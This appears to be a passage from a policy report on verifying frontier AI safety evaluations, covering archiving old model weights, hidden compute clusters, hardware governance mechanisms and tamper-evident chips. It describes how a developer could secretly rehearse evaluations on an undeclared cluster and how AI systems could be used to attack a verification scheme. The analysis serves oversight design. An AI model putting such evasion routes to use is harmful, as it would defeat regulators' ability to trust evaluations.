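Replication also requires the same model, and developers replace their models every few months. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to a tested version after newer ones appear. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that replication may require a nearly identical version and full documentation, but says both are often difficult to provide.

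Storing old weights is cheap: five terabytes cost about $100 a month at a typical cloud price of about two cents per gigabyte a month. Running the old model is harder, because the verifier needs the original software and, for an exact match, chips of the same generation. A regulator could require developers to keep the weights, harness and software while the safety case is in use and for some years afterwards, and to test once a year that the archived version still runs. If a model is too dangerous to keep in working order, the regulator should re-run the important tests before the developer deletes it.

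### Undeclared hardware

These checks cover only the computers that a verifier knows about. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that rules based on computing power rely on developers' own figures, which the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent technical way to verify.

A state could secretly assemble enough hardware to train a large model. Scher and Thiergart consider a hidden cluster of 5,000 H100 chips, which would draw about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already exceed ten megawatts, so the cluster would not stand out. Twenty such clusters in different places could train a large model, and a state could afford this even if splitting the work raised the cost by 30%.

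A developer could use the same cluster to rehearse evaluations in secret. Its 5,000 chips provide 3.6 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, enough for 90,000 runs of the invented evaluation if each run takes 40 chip-hours.

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how soon they could be ready. Cloud companies' billing records are usable today, but they do not cover a developer's own data centres. Software that classifies computing jobs has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips, which would count calculations directly, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach widespread use. If work had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, the meters would become common between late 2031 and 2034.

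Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory and install cameras where they are used. This would make a secret cluster harder to assemble in future, but inspectors would not find chips that a state had already hidden.

Most of these tools are designed to detect large training runs, and a secret evaluation is far too small for them to pick up. The verifier can still make rehearsals less useful by adding fresh tasks after the developer's commitment and by testing the model in a second harness. Neither step helps if the state is developing a different model in secret. For that case, Scher and Thiergart rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies, but they are unsure how well these would work.

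Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, because no chip can resist every attack by a state. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors apply this principle when they put seals on nuclear material. A state can break a seal, but the inspectors will see that it was broken.

More capable AI could weaken even this standard. Scher and Thiergart imagine a state using 100,000 expert-level AI systems to attack a verification scheme built to resist a thousand human specialists. If such an attack succeeded, tamper-resistant chips would be slow to replace. Logs are easier to repair because operators can renew the timestamps if someone notices the threat in time.
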